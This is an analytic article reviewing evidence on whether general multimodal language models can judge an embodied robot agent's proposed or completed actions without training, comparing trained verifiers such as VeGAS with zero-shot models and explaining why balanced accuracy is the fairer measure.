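# Can general multimodal language models judge an embodied agent's next action without training?

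## What the judge is asked and how its verdicts are scored

An embodied agent is a robot, physical or simulated, that perceives a scene and acts in it. Many recent agents run on multimodal language models, which take in text and images and produce text. These agents make mistakes, and one remedy is to have a second model, called a verifier, check each action before the agent carries it out. A verifier judges whether a proposed action or a finished attempt is correct. Developers can train a verifier on labelled examples of right and wrong behaviour, or they can prompt a general model that has no training for robot work or for judging it. Researchers disagree about whether prompting a general model works.

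A household example shows what the judge has to do. A simulated robot is told to grab a tennis racket from between two beds and then turn on a lamp. It proposes to pick up the racket, which is the first thing the instruction mentions. But the robot has not yet looked for the racket, and in this simulator trying to grasp an unseen object fails, so the right first step is to find it. The example comes from *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to insert a plausible mistake into the record of a successful run and explain why the new action was wrong.

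To reject that proposal, a judge has to know the goal (a racket, then a lamp), the steps the robot has already taken (none of them a search), and the present state of the scene (no racket in view). It also has to know that the robot can only pick up an object it has located and can reach, and what the action would change if it worked. Other cases from the same work show that a robot can get any one of these wrong and the rest right. One robot, sent to put a book on "the large comfortable lounging spot", looks for an armchair when the goal is the sofa. Another tries to put a bowl on a table with an empty gripper, after failing to pick the bowl up. A third finds the lamp and turns it off.

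In these examples, Singhi and colleagues told the labelling model to count an action as correct if it advances the task, even if the reasoning behind it is mistaken. A robot that has misread "cleanser" and is looking for a bowl therefore gets a yes for going to the kitchen counter, where the cleanser might also be, but a no for picking up the bowl. The standard is sensible, but borderline cases are debatable, and no simulator settles them. Because no ground truth exists for the correctness of a single action, Singhi and colleagues had to use a language model to estimate how often their agent proposed at least one correct action.

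### The policy, its actions and its view of the scene

The model that proposes the agent's actions is its policy. A policy π(a | L, h) gives the probability of each action a, given the instruction L and the history h of earlier actions and images. A developer can therefore sample from the policy several times at the same moment and get different proposals for a verifier to choose between.

*EMBODIEDBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for embodied agents, defines two levels of action. A low-level action is a numerical motion command. For a robot arm, it is typically a list of seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for the change in rotation and one for whether the gripper is open or closed. A high-level action is a named step, such as "find a hand towel", which a separate controller turns into a sequence of low-level actions. These might be turning, scanning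 the room and moving towards the towel. One of the benchmark's household environments has eight kinds of high-level action (find, pick up, put down, open, close, turn on, turn off and slice). Combined with the objects in a scene, these give between 171 and 298 possible actions.

A verifier needs different skills for high-level and low-level actions. Experiments with high-level actions usually assume that a controller carries out any permitted step correctly, so the verifier only has to catch errors of meaning and order, such as choosing the wrong object or place, or taking a step too early. Low-level candidates may all aim at the right object and differ only in geometry. In *VeriSpace* (2026), a trained verifier for seven-number commands must distinguish subtly different motions and find the one that is spatially valid and most likely to help complete the task. A model's ability to notice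 that a sponge is not a sports object is little evidence that it can make these spatial judgments.

The agent can't see the full state of its world in either setting. It gets an image from its viewpoint, and the racket may be behind a bed or the apple inside a closed fridge. Researchers call this partial observability, and it affects the verifier too. Singhi and colleagues' verifier receives the instruction, the earlier actions, the current image, the proposed action and the policy's written reasoning for it. If the robot tried to pick up a bowl two steps ago, the list of actions records only the attempt, so the verifier has to work out from the image or the policy's reasoning whether the bowl is now in the gripper.

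A general model works zero-shot when it gets a prompt but no training or worked examples for the task. A trained verifier is a model that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further, on actions or attempts labelled correct or incorrect.

### Judging before and after execution

A verifier can judge before execution whether a proposed action is right, or judge after execution, from images or video, whether an attempt succeeded. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, define these judgments as separate functions. The first takes the task, a proposed plan and an image of the starting scene, and returns correct or incorrect. The second takes the task, one step of the plan, and images from before and after that step. *MotorMind* (2026), which controls a robot arm with general models, judges steps after execution. Its verifier receives the scene before a step, the current scene and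 the robot's own claim in a prompt, and decides whether the step "actually happened".

Judging finished attempts and judging proposed actions are different problems because only the first comes with an image of the result. A judge of finished attempts doesn't have to predict the outcome, though the outcome may be hard to make out. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), a benchmark of recorded robot attempts, gives examples such as a peg that stops just short of insertion or a gripper that looks closed but never made contact. A judge of proposed actions must work out what the action requires and what would follow from it.

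The right answer can also differ before and after execution. Take the robot that has to move a sports object and proposes to pick up a sponge. A judge asked to assess that choice before execution should say no. If the robot then lifts the sponge cleanly, a judge asked whether it picked up the sponge should say yes, and both verdicts are correct. When a well-chosen grasp slips, the right answers are yes before execution and no afterward. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore exclude failures in which the intended action was already inappropriate, and they state that their scores do not show whether a model can spot a bad plan or anticipate a failure.

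Pacaud and colleagues tested the same models on judging executions and judging plans, and found that which task a model scored higher on could depend on the dataset. On RoboFail, a set of robot failures, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right about 80% of executions and 67% of plans. On UR5-Fail, which Pacaud and colleagues collected with a different procedure, it was right about 77% of executions and 85% of plans. Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2-8B, a model with training in reasoning about physical scenes, also did better on executions in RoboFail (78%, against 53% for plans) and better on plans in UR5-Fail (67%, against 59% for executions). The RoboFail figures for plans rest on only 30 cases, so a single answer changes them by more than three points. In UR5-Fail, the failed executions came from real robot runs, while the faulty plans were made by deliberately editing correct ones. Judging a whole plan also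 involves more than judging one next action. The results are too rough to show which task is harder, but they do show that a score on one can't be read as a score on the other.

### Yes or no, a score, or a choice

The simplest verdict is yes or no. Singhi and colleagues trained a verifier that writes out its reasoning before giving this verdict. If the answer is no, the agent can stop and plan again. Pacaud and colleagues use their verifier this way, feeding its explanation back to the planner and allowing up to three retries.

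A score puts the candidates on a scale. One way to get a score from a yes-or-no judge is to ask repeatedly, with some randomness in the model's output, and take the average. Singhi and colleagues ask five times, count each yes as 1 and each no as 0, and so arrive at a score between 0 and 1 for each action. Other verifiers produce a number directly. Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained a small network to score short sequences of arm motions. The quantity it estimates is

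Q(x, U) = Pr(success | x, U, then the usual policy),

where x is what the robot has observed and done so far and U is the sequence of motions under consideration. In words, it is the chance that the whole task ends well if the robot makes these motions now and afterwards carries on as it normally would. This is a different notion of correctness from "advances the task". It depends on the policy that takes over: a clumsy reach scores higher if the policy is good at recovering from clumsy reaches.

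The third form is a choice between candidates. In the same experiments, Hsieh and colleagues had GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, neither trained for the task, choose between two candidate motion sequences using images and recent history. The model doesn't have to set a standard, because it only has to pick the better candidate. But if both are bad, the robot executes a bad one.

Scores are mostly useful for best-of-N selection. The policy samples N candidate actions, the verifier scores each one, and the agent executes the highest-scoring one. The agent then looks at the scene again and repeats the process. In the racket example, suppose the policy samples "pick up the racket", "find the racket" and "turn on the lamp". If the verifier is asked about each action five times and approves them once, five times and twice respectively, their scores are 0.2, 1.0 and 0.4, so the agent executes "find the racket".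 Singhi and colleagues used 16 candidates per step, and Hsieh and colleagues used two. The method can only help if at least one candidate is good, so the gain depends on the policy as well as the verifier.

The form of a verifier's verdict determines which of its faults matter. If a verifier outputs "yes" for every candidate, they all score 1.0 and selection becomes arbitrary. If it scores every candidate too high but ranks them correctly, selection still works well. The same verifier would be a poor gate, however, because it would let nearly every bad action through.

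### Measuring a judge

For yes-or-no verdicts, the basic measures are two rates. "Positive" here always means correct or successful. The true positive rate is the share of correct cases that the verifier approves, and the true negative rate is the share of incorrect cases that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two:

balanced accuracy = (true positive rate + true negative rate) / 2.

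A verifier that approves everything has a true positive rate of 1 and a true negative rate of 0, which average to 0.50. One that rejects everything also scores 0.50, and one that flips a coin scores 0.50 on average. Chance is therefore 0.50 regardless of the mix of correct and incorrect actions in the test set.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, lacks this property. If p is the share of correct cases in the test set, then

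plain accuracy = p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × true negative rate,

so the same verifier gets a different figure whenever p changes. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show that several other common measures have the same weakness. Precision, the share of approved cases that really were correct, falls when correct cases are rare even if the judge behaves exactly as before. The F1 score combines precision with the true positive rate and leaves correct rejections out of its formula altogether, which is an odd omission for a device whose main purpose is to stop bad actions. Collot and colleagues were writing about language models that grade other models' text, but the argument is purely statistical and carries over to robots. It also survives differences in labelling. Some robotics papers count a detected failure as the positive case, and swapping the labels exchanges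 the two rates without changing their mean.

RoboFAC-7B, a model that its developers trained to detect and explain robot failures, shows how large the effect can be. Navasardyan and colleagues tested it, after execution, on 30 failed and 30 successful attempts from its own developers' data. It rejected all 30 failures, for a true negative rate of 1.00. It also rejected 28 of the 30 successes, for a true positive rate of 2/30, or 0.067. Its balanced accuracy is the mean of these, 0.53. Yet its developers had reported an accuracy of 80.6%. Their test set held 960 failures and 244 successes, and applying the two measured rates to that mix gives

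(960/1204) × 1.00 + (244/1204) × 0.067 = 0.811,

within half a percentage point of the published figure.

| | 30 failures, 30 successes | 960 failures, 244 successes |
|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC-7B, plain accuracy | 0.533 | 0.811 (calculated) |
| Answering "failure" every time, plain accuracy | 0.500 | 0.797 |
| RoboFAC-7B, balanced accuracy | 0.533 | 0.533 |

The middle row is the most informative. A robot that relied on this detector would redo almost every job it had already finished. A program that ignored the video and always answered "failure" would have scored 79.7% on the larger set. Sixty attempts are a small sample, and the true positive rate is especially uncertain, but even a rate of 0.20 would raise the balanced accuracy only to 0.60.

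Balanced accuracy also shows how much a judge understates the difference between two systems' success rates, which helps in interpreting the middling scores common in this field. Collot and colleagues show that the expected difference in the judge's estimates is the true difference multiplied by (2 × balanced accuracy − 1). At a balanced accuracy of 0.75, the multiplier is 0.5, so a policy that is ten points better than another will appear, on average, five points better.

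The measure weighs the two kinds of error equally, although approving a bad action may break a mug while rejecting a good one may only require another sample. It also does not apply directly to choices between two candidates. Collot and colleagues note that plain accuracy is suitable there, because every pair contains one better and one worse option. No measure of verdicts shows whether the agent performs better as a result, so researchers also compare task success rates, the share of tasks the agent completes, with and without the verifier. Singhi and colleagues and Hsieh and colleagues both report their main results this way, so their figures are not on the same scale as those of Navasardyan and colleagues.

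Singhi and colleagues hold that verifying actions takes special training, because using a general model as the verifier did not improve their household agents. To establish this, they need to show that the verifier failed because it lacked training, rather than because that particular model was weak. By contrast, Navasardyan and colleagues found that all but the smallest of their general models outscored every detector trained for the purpose. Their evidence comes entirely from finished attempts, so relying on it to choose an agent's next action requires showing that the advantage remains when the judge can't see an outcome.

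## The case that a verifier must be trained

A standard dataset of household tasks contains only correct robot actions. A model can learn from it what a good next step looks like, but not what makes a step bad, because the dataset has no examples of plausible but wrong steps. General models have learned from far more text and images, but they have not been trained to judge whether a given action, in a given scene, brings a robot closer to its goal. Singhi and colleagues argue that a verifier needs this training. On their project's web page, they call verification "a distinct skill" that "has to be learned". Their method, VeGAS (Verifier-Guided Action Selection), is the most direct test of this idea for judging actions before they are executed.

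In the central comparison, the policy, the zero-shot verifier and the trained verifier all start from Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a small open model with 3 billion parameters. Both verifiers judge candidates from the same policy, under the same procedure. If only the trained verifier helps, neither sampling extra candidates nor model size can explain the difference.

### Eighty verdicts for every step

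An ordinary agent executes whichever action its policy rates most probable. It may fetch a banana reliably but fail when asked for a yellow curved fruit, and nothing checks the action before the robot executes it. VeGAS guards against such mistakes with best-of-N selection. At each step, it generates 16 candidate actions, scores each by the average of five yes-or-no verdicts from a verifier, and picks the one with the highest score.

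The verifier can give only six scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so ties are likely. It scores each action together with the reasoning behind it. If the policy proposes "find the racket" twice for different reasons, the verifier judges the two proposals separately and may score them differently.

With 16 candidates, each step takes 16 calls to the policy and 80 to the verifier, or 96 in total, where an ordinary agent makes one. The calls can run in parallel, so Singhi and colleagues measured a much smaller rise in waiting time, from 3 seconds per step to 6 with eight candidates and 8 with 16. These waits are tolerable between household steps such as finding a lamp and switching it on, but running the calls in parallel doesn't reduce the total computation. An episode of 32 steps, the longest that one of their two benchmarks allows, would need 3,072 calls.

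The estimates of how often the policy proposes at least one correct action came from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They were 68% with two candidates, 79% with four, and 89% with ten. By these estimates, a perfect verifier choosing among ten candidates would still have no correct action to pick about 11% of the time.

### Turning successes into failures

Training a verifier takes examples of wrong actions, and Singhi and colleagues had o3 invent them. They began with about 4,500 successful trajectories from one simulator and 6,500 from another. A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, with its instruction, images and actions. For each one, o3 wrote a matching failed trajectory in which the agent makes a mistake.

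Singhi and colleagues, who print their prompt in full, asked o3 for mistakes that a real agent would be likely to make. The agent might take the wrong object, but this had to be similar to the right one, so an orange could replace an apple but a remote control could not. It might also choose the wrong receptacle, such as a sofa instead of a bed, or violate a precondition, such as by trying to put food in a microwave without opening the door. They also suggested errors of order (placing an object in the sink, taking it out, and only then turning on the tap) and tasks left half done.

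Each constructed failure must begin with the agent misunderstanding the task, and the agent must show no sign of noticing the mistake. Its reasoning and action then agree with each other but not with the instruction. A verifier can't learn to catch such errors by looking for contradictions in what the agent writes, so it has to check the reasoning and action against the instruction.

For every action in both the successful and the failed trajectories, o3 then wrote an explanation and a verdict. The verdict depends on context. In one example, the instruction is to put a glass vase on a table, but the agent has picked up a wine bottle. Its next action is to look for a dining table, which o3 labelled incorrect, though it would be right if the agent were holding a vase. Singhi and colleagues drew equal numbers of correct and incorrect actions from the pool and fine-tuned the verifier to reproduce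 o3's explanations and verdicts.

Some of those labels are probably wrong. In *Learning from Trials and Errors*, Hong, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 in a similar way, to write household trajectories and score the actions in them. GPT-5's scores agreed with a physics simulator 85% of the time and with human judges 80% of the time. After they discarded every trajectory that the simulator contradicted, agreement with the human judges rose to 98%. Singhi and colleagues trained directly on o3's verdicts, and their verifier still improved, which suggests that the method can tolerate some wrong labels.

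Developers can also train a useful verifier with labels from a cheaper, non-frontier model. Singhi and colleagues replaced o3 with Qwen-3-VL-8B-thinking, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and repeated the process. On the benchmark where the policy alone completed 65% of tasks, the verifier trained on o3's data raised the figure to 71%, and the one trained on the smaller model's data raised it to 69%.

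### Results in two simulators

LangR, the first benchmark, has eight kinds of household task with 100 instructions each. Four kinds change the wording of instructions that the agent met in training, and four change what the agent has to do. These are the success rates that Singhi and colleagues report, in per cent:

| LangR task | No verifier | Zero-shot verifier | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
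| Instruction rephrased | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| Object named by its context | 50 | 50 | 52 |
| Irrelevant text added | 85 | 85 | 92 |
| Object named by its description | 59 | 48 | 62 |
| Three objects to move | 64 | 65 | 82 |
| New pairings of object and instruction | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Every object of one kind | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Conditional instruction | 42 | 40 | 48 |
| Average | 65 | 64 | 71 |

The average scores are the simplest evidence for training. Checking 16 candidates with an untrained model left the agent's average about the same, while checking them with a trained copy of the same model raised it by six points. Singhi and colleagues describe the gains as consistent across all categories, which is accurate except for pairings of familiar objects with new instructions, where the score stayed at 97% and had little room to rise.

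The gains are also uneven. Tasks that involve moving three objects account for 18 of the 46 points that the trained verifier added across the eight rows, and without that row the average gain would be four points. The policy's starting score on those tasks was also rather low. A version that Singhi and colleagues trained to act without written reasoning had reached 68%, and an older system called SemLang had reached 80%. Part of the largest gain may therefore be performance that the policy had lost because of the written reasoning.

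The zero-shot verifier's verdicts changed what the agent did, slightly for the worse on average. With the verifier, the agent scored 11 points lower when instructions described an object ("a yellow curved fruit") instead of naming it, and five points higher when it had to find every object of one kind.

The second benchmark, EB-ALFRED, is one of the household environments in EmbodiedBench and has six categories of 50 tasks each. Singhi and colleagues ran it with the same Qwen model and then with Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters. Gemma served as policy and verifier in turn.

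| EB-ALFRED category | Qwen, no verifier | Qwen, zero-shot | Qwen, trained | Gemma, no verifier | Gemma, zero-shot | Gemma, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 62 | 64 | 67 | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| Common sense | 40 | 41 | 46 | 50 | 55 | 56 |
| Complex instructions | 58 | 53 | 62 | 56 | 61 | 67 |
| Long horizon | 22 | 24 | 34 | 28 | 27 | 25 |
| Spatial | 34 | 35 | 43 | 34 | 32 | 37 |
| Visual appearance | 48 | 46 | 41 | 56 | 49 | 53 |
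| Average | 44 | 44 | 49 | 48 | 48 | 51 |

The averages follow the same pattern for both models, which is good evidence that the pattern does not depend on a quirk of Qwen. Results for individual task types are more mixed. With the trained verifier, Qwen's success on tasks that identify objects by colour or shape fell from 48% to 41%. Gemma's fell from 56% to 53%, and its success on long tasks fell from 28% to 25%. Gemma's untrained verifier did almost as well as the trained one on basic and common-sense tasks. The project's web page lists a starting score of 38% and a gain of 13 points for Gemma, but that row repeats figures from a different experiment. The paper reports a starting score of 48% and a gain of three points.

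These benchmarks are small. Five points on EB-ALFRED is 15 tasks out of 300, and three points is nine. If the tasks are a random sample of those the agent might meet, a success rate of 45% on 300 of them has a standard error of almost three points. The margins of one or two points that Singhi and colleagues report beside their averages measure only how much the result varied over three runs on the same tasks. Comparing verifiers on identical tasks makes the differences more reliable than using two separate samples would, and the LangR result is more reliable because it covers 800 instructions. But the Gemma gain could be due to chance, and so could most of the drops in single categories, where one task is worth two points.

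Singhi and colleagues also compared VeGAS with majority voting, in which the policy samples many actions and the agent executes the most common one. Both methods had the same number of model calls, so voting could use six times as many samples. As the number of calls grew, the success rate rose faster with VeGAS. The trained verifier therefore adds information that counting the policy's own preferences does not provide.

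The small trained Qwen verifier also improved much larger policies that had no training for the benchmark. Average success on EB-ALFRED rose from 30% to 38% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, from 24% to 35% for InternVL-3.5-38B and from 19% to 23% for Gemma-3-27B, although success on spatial tasks fell by a point or two for the Qwen and Gemma policies. The verifier had learned from reasoning in o3's style, and these policies write in their own styles, so it can't have been relying only on familiar phrasing. A developer who can't fine-tune a large policy could instead improve its choices with a verifier one twenty-fourth of its size.

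Hong and colleagues reached a compatible result with a different method. Most of the gain in their agent's success came only after the model that judged its actions had learned from their consequences. Their agent also samples several actions and has a model score each one from 0 to 100 before execution. They first fine-tuned that model a little, mainly to make its output usable. On long household tasks, scoring raised the agent's success rate from 10.4% to 12.5%. When they then trained both the policy and the scorer during deployment, using the agent's own later assessments of how its actions had turned out, success rose to 33.7%. Training only the policy gave 12.2%, and training only the scorer gave 22.2%.

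### What the training adds

The experiments show that training helped the small verifiers, but they show less clearly what the verifiers learned. They may have learned to interpret scenes better. Singhi and colleagues tested this by training a version of the verifier that receives no image, only the rest of the usual input as text. It matched the full verifier on LangR, at 71%, and reached 47.5% on EB-ALFRED, against 49% with images.

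So the trained verifier hardly needs images. Singhi and colleagues point out that it still gets some visual information without them, because the policy's reasoning describes the scene in words ("having arrived at the sink"). They also suspect that present benchmarks contain few cases where the correct judgment depends on an obstructed view or a fine visual distinction. Their training method is consistent with this, since they updated the full verifier's language component and left its image encoder fixed.

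A verifier that gets its view of the scene from the policy tends to inherit the policy's mistakes. In one case from the paper, the instruction specifies a clean "flipping tool", meaning a spatula. The policy misreads this as a knife and proposes to find one. The verifier approves, and its explanation repeats the misreading as if it were part of the instruction. In another case, the robot is holding a lettuce that belongs in the fridge and proposes to close the fridge door. The verifier correctly rejects this, but its explanation is that the lettuce must "remain inside", when the lettuce is still in the gripper.

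The drop on tasks about visual appearance may have the same source, since the policy's account is the poorest substitute for looking on these tasks. There is little evidence for this, however. When the same verifier judged actions from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, success on those tasks rose from 32% to 47%, perhaps because a larger policy describes the scene more accurately.

Training may also have taught the verifier the rules of the simulator. In EB-ALFRED, a robot must find an object before it can pick it up, a "lounging spot" in an instruction means the object named Sofa, and either a desk lamp or a floor lamp satisfies a task that calls for a lamp. Thousands of worked examples from the ALFRED data would teach all of this. That knowledge would also explain why a 3-billion-parameter verifier could help a 72-billion-parameter policy that had no such examples. Training is a reasonable way to learn these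 rules, but knowing them is narrower than a general skill of verification, and a developer could write some of them into a prompt.

An untrained model may also fail to give its answer in a usable form. Hong and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the same model that Singhi and colleagues used, on packing objects into a cupboard. Human annotators rated the content of its assessments highly, but only 27% of its outputs followed the required structure. Fine-tuning raised that to 99%, and Hong and colleagues concluded that the model had lacked only the right format. Their format was more demanding than a yes or no at the end of a paragraph, so the 27% figure doesn't apply to VeGAS. Still, part of a trained verifier's advantage may come from answering in the right form.

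Measuring the accuracy of the verdicts would help distinguish between these explanations. Singhi and colleagues report the agent's success rate with each verifier, which is what users care about, but not the verifier's true positive and true negative rates. An agent can have a 64% success rate because its verifier approves nearly everything, rejects nearly everything, or gives nearly random verdicts, and each of these faults needs a different remedy.

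Comparing the zero-shot verifier with a random choice among the same 16 sampled actions would show whether it was useless or only weak. Without a verifier, the agent took the policy's most probable action. With one, it chose among actions that the policy had sampled with some randomness, which are often worse. If random choice completed, say, 58% of the LangR tasks, then an untrained verifier that brought the agent back to 64% would be able to tell good actions from bad to some extent. It still wouldn't be worth using, because its 96 calls would leave the success rate where it was without a verifier.

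### Larger models choosing between two steps

The VeGAS results concern small models, so the case for training also needs evidence that larger general models judge badly. *Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provided some. It is a benchmark of 1,136 pairs of answers to tasks for AI agents, and a judge has to pick the better answer in each pair. Of these pairs, 247 concern planning the next step in driving, housework or the game Minecraft. The judge sees one image, the task and two proposed steps with their reasoning, but no image of any outcome.

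Judging these pairs requires looking at the image. In a driving example, a car is travelling at 80 km/h on a clear road. One answer reports a 60 km/h speed limit sign and proposes slowing down. The other reports no relevant signs and proposes to keep driving. Both answers are coherent, and only the image shows whether the sign is there. A verifier without images, of the kind that did so well on LangR, would have to guess which description is correct.

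Men and colleagues took the answers from ten models, so the mistakes are ones that models really make. They presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because judges often favour the first answer. Random guessing scores 50%.

On the 247 pairs, GPT-4o chose the better step 68.2% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58.9% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 57.7%. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 49.6% and GPT-4o mini 48.8%, no better than guessing. The same models did better on 163 pairs that tested only what was in a scene or where it was, with 74.8% for GPT-4o and 72.7% for Qwen2-VL-72B. At that time, a general model with 72 billion parameters could often identify the right description of a room but could not reliably choose the better next step. Men and colleagues concluded that judges of agents' actions need specialised training.

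The scores are lower than they would be on an ordinary sample of pairs, because Men and colleagues selected for difficulty. They drew ten candidate pairs for each task, had three small models judge them, and kept pairs that these models found moderately or very hard. The three small models scored between 34% and 41% on the remaining pairs, well below chance, because the selection favoured pairs they had got wrong. Men and colleagues found that such pairs were also harder for other models. This filtering is good for ranking judges, but it means that 49.6% does not measure how often Qwen2-VL-72B would choose correctly between two steps that a robot happened to propose.

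The instructions to the judges may have lowered the scores further. Men and colleagues had them choose an answer without explaining it, whereas the verifiers in VeGAS reason in writing before each verdict. The benchmark shows that the general models of 2024 were poor at this task, and all of the models it tested are now at least two generations old. Because it includes no judge with specialised training, it doesn't show whether training or a better general model would improve the results.

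### Whether a stronger model would need the training

No verifier in the VeGAS experiments had more than 4 billion parameters. The experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-72B only as a policy, never to judge its own candidates. The small trained verifier raised that model's success rate from 30% to 38%, but the experiments did not test the natural alternative of using the 72-billion-parameter model itself as the verifier, without verifier training. Singhi and colleagues state in general terms that multimodal models do not work as verifiers off the shelf, but their evidence comes from two small models.

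The gap is more conspicuous because every label the trained verifier learned from began as a judgment by o3, itself a general model. Labelling actions well enough to teach a verifier doesn't show that o3 could have been the verifier, because labelling was the easier job. When o3 labelled the training data, it could see the whole successful trajectory, including a flag showing whether each action had worked, and it had planted the mistakes itself. A verifier in use has none of these advantages.

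That reply does not cover Singhi and colleagues' other use of o3. They had it judge the policy's sampled actions to estimate how often the samples included a correct one. o3 had neither written these actions nor planted mistakes in them, so the task was very close to a verifier's, and they trusted its verdicts enough to publish the estimate. Using o3 here was reasonable, since wrong approvals and wrong rejections partly cancel in an average, though they don't when a verifier has to choose an action. It is still odd that they did not also test o3 as the verifier and count the completed tasks.

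o3 also seems to have been a strict judge. It rated at least one of two sampled actions correct only 68% of the time, so a single sample can have been correct no more often than that. An agent that needed four correct steps in a row at that rate would complete about 21% of its tasks, but the policy completed 65%. Choosing the most probable action instead of a random sample would account for some of the difference. The rest suggests that many of the actions o3 counted as incorrect, such as looking in the wrong cupboard, did no lasting harm. A verifier is right to reject these actions if the standard is whether they advance the task, but rejecting them is of little use.

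The best evidence that larger models can judge household steps without training comes from a text-only study. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) gave four general models the written action sequences from 100 episodes of TEACh, a dataset in which people steer a simulated robot through household tasks. The people made mistakes, such as picking up a remote control while cooking or turning a microwave off before turning it on. The models had to flag redundant, irrelevant or contradictory steps and point out missing ones. Hariharan and colleagues compared the flags with human annotations.

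OpenAI's o4-mini found 80% of the errors, and 93% of the steps it flagged were real errors. DeepSeek-R1 found 68% with no false alarms. Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4 Scout each found 74%, and 90% and 85% of their flags were correct, respectively. Hand-written rules found 22%. Hariharan and colleagues count an error as the positive case, so the share of errors found is in effect a true negative rate. Their figures do not give the true positive rate, but they suggest a likely lower limit. For every 100 errors, o4-mini raised 80 correct flags and about six false ones. If the sequences contain at least as many correct steps as errors, which is likely in demonstrations by people, then o4-mini wrongly flagged at most about 6% of the correct steps. That would put its balanced accuracy at about 0.87 or higher, with no training and a short prompt.

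This result is hard to reconcile with the view that verification has to be learned from robot data. It is not a direct refutation, because the judges had the easier task of reviewing complete sequences. A full sequence shows that the robot never used the remote control, while a verifier in the middle of the episode has to predict whether it will. The mistakes were also different, and a person's idle detour is easier to spot than the choice of an armchair instead of a sofa. The lack of images would normally be a third objection, but it is a weak one here because the trained verifier in VeGAS did about as well without them.

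The general models available now are much stronger at the underlying work. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, had ten models act as agents in 157 planning tasks, many of them household procedures. OpenAI's Astra completed 80.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 70.1%. An open Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, several times the size of any verifier in VeGAS, completed 19.1%. A Qwen model with 397 billion parameters also completed 19.1%, so size alone does not explain the gap. Because general models differ this much, the failure of one with 3 billion parameters is very weak evidence about the best of them.

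These figures measure how well a model acts, and a model that plans well may still be poor at checking plans. Huang and colleagues saw some of this in a supplementary experiment where models reviewed their own answers. The reviews fixed certain errors, such as out-of-range coordinates, but introduced new mistakes about how objects relate to one another and made some correct judgments incorrect.

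## The case for general models over specialised ones

The VeGAS experiments compared a trained verifier with an untrained copy of the same small model. A developer choosing a verifier would also want to know how a specialised model compares with the best available general model. Navasardyan and colleagues make that comparison in their benchmark, FailBench, but only for judging after execution.

Most earlier tests of failure detectors used a single collection of recordings, often the developers' own. A detector can do well on such a test by learning patterns specific to one robot, one camera position or one way of staging failures. FailBench therefore combines recordings from many laboratories.

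### 2,197 attempts from 14 sources

Navasardyan and colleagues screened about 30 public datasets and kept 14, 12 from real robots and two from simulators. The tasks include moving objects around a table, kitchen chores, fitting parts together and transferring items between bins. They drew 2,197 attempts from these datasets, with 1,176 failures and 1,021 successes.

About three quarters of the failures are organic, meaning that a policy or a person steering the robot tried to do the task and failed. In the planned failures, someone made the mistake on purpose or the robot followed a script that led to it. The synthetic failures are recordings of successes that researchers later altered or relabelled, for example by editing the motion so that the arm moves the wrong object. For one source, the origin of the failures is undocumented. A benchmark made mostly of organic failures is a better guide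 to ordinary use, because staged mistakes tend to be more conspicuous and edited recordings may contain traces of the editing.

The labels come from the original datasets. In one of them, the person operating the robot rated each attempt from 0 to 9, and Navasardyan and colleagues counted ratings of 0 and 1 as failures and the rest as successes. In the simulated sources, the simulator checked whether the goal had been reached. Several datasets also have a middle category, such as "suboptimal" or partial progress, which the benchmark mostly leaves out. Omitting these cases makes the labels more reliable but the test easier than real use, where a judge would also have to rule on borderline attempts.

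Six of the 13 models are general models: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-4o and three sizes of Qwen3-VL. Two were trained for robot work but not to detect failures. The other five were built to detect failures. They include Guardian, the verifier that Pacaud and colleagues trained, and RoboFAC-7B, whose high published accuracy depended on a test set full of failures. Navasardyan and colleagues used each developer's recommended prompt and settings where these existed. Models that could not take video received 32 evenly spaced still frames from the recording.

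The main score is balanced accuracy, calculated for each source and then averaged. One source contains only failures, so the average covers the other 13 sources. Every source counts equally, whether it has 300 attempts or 60, which makes some of the small sources influential. One small source has only 13 successes, so wrongly rejecting one of them lowers that source's score by nearly four percentage points.

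### The ranking

| Model | Type | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 |
| Gemma-4-31B | General | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 0.65 |
| Guardian | Purpose-built detector | 0.63 |
| RoboReward-8B | Purpose-built detector | 0.62 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Trained for robot work | 0.61 |
| ViFailback-8B | Purpose-built detector | 0.59 |
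| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Trained for robot work | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | General | 0.53 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Purpose-built detector | 0.51 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Purpose-built detector | 0.50 |

The best general model's balanced accuracy is 0.14 higher than that of the best purpose-built detector, which is a large gap in practice. By the formula from Collot and colleagues, a judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.77 shows about 54% of the true difference between two policies' success rates, compared with about 26% for a judge at 0.63. Even so, Gemini 3 Flash was wrong in about a quarter of its verdicts.

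It is less clear which general model is best. When Navasardyan and colleagues pooled all the attempts instead of averaging over sources, Gemma scored 0.76 and Gemini 0.74. When they ran both models again for a later experiment, Gemini scored 0.773 and Gemma 0.768. The two are effectively tied, which matters because anyone can download Gemma and run it on their own hardware.

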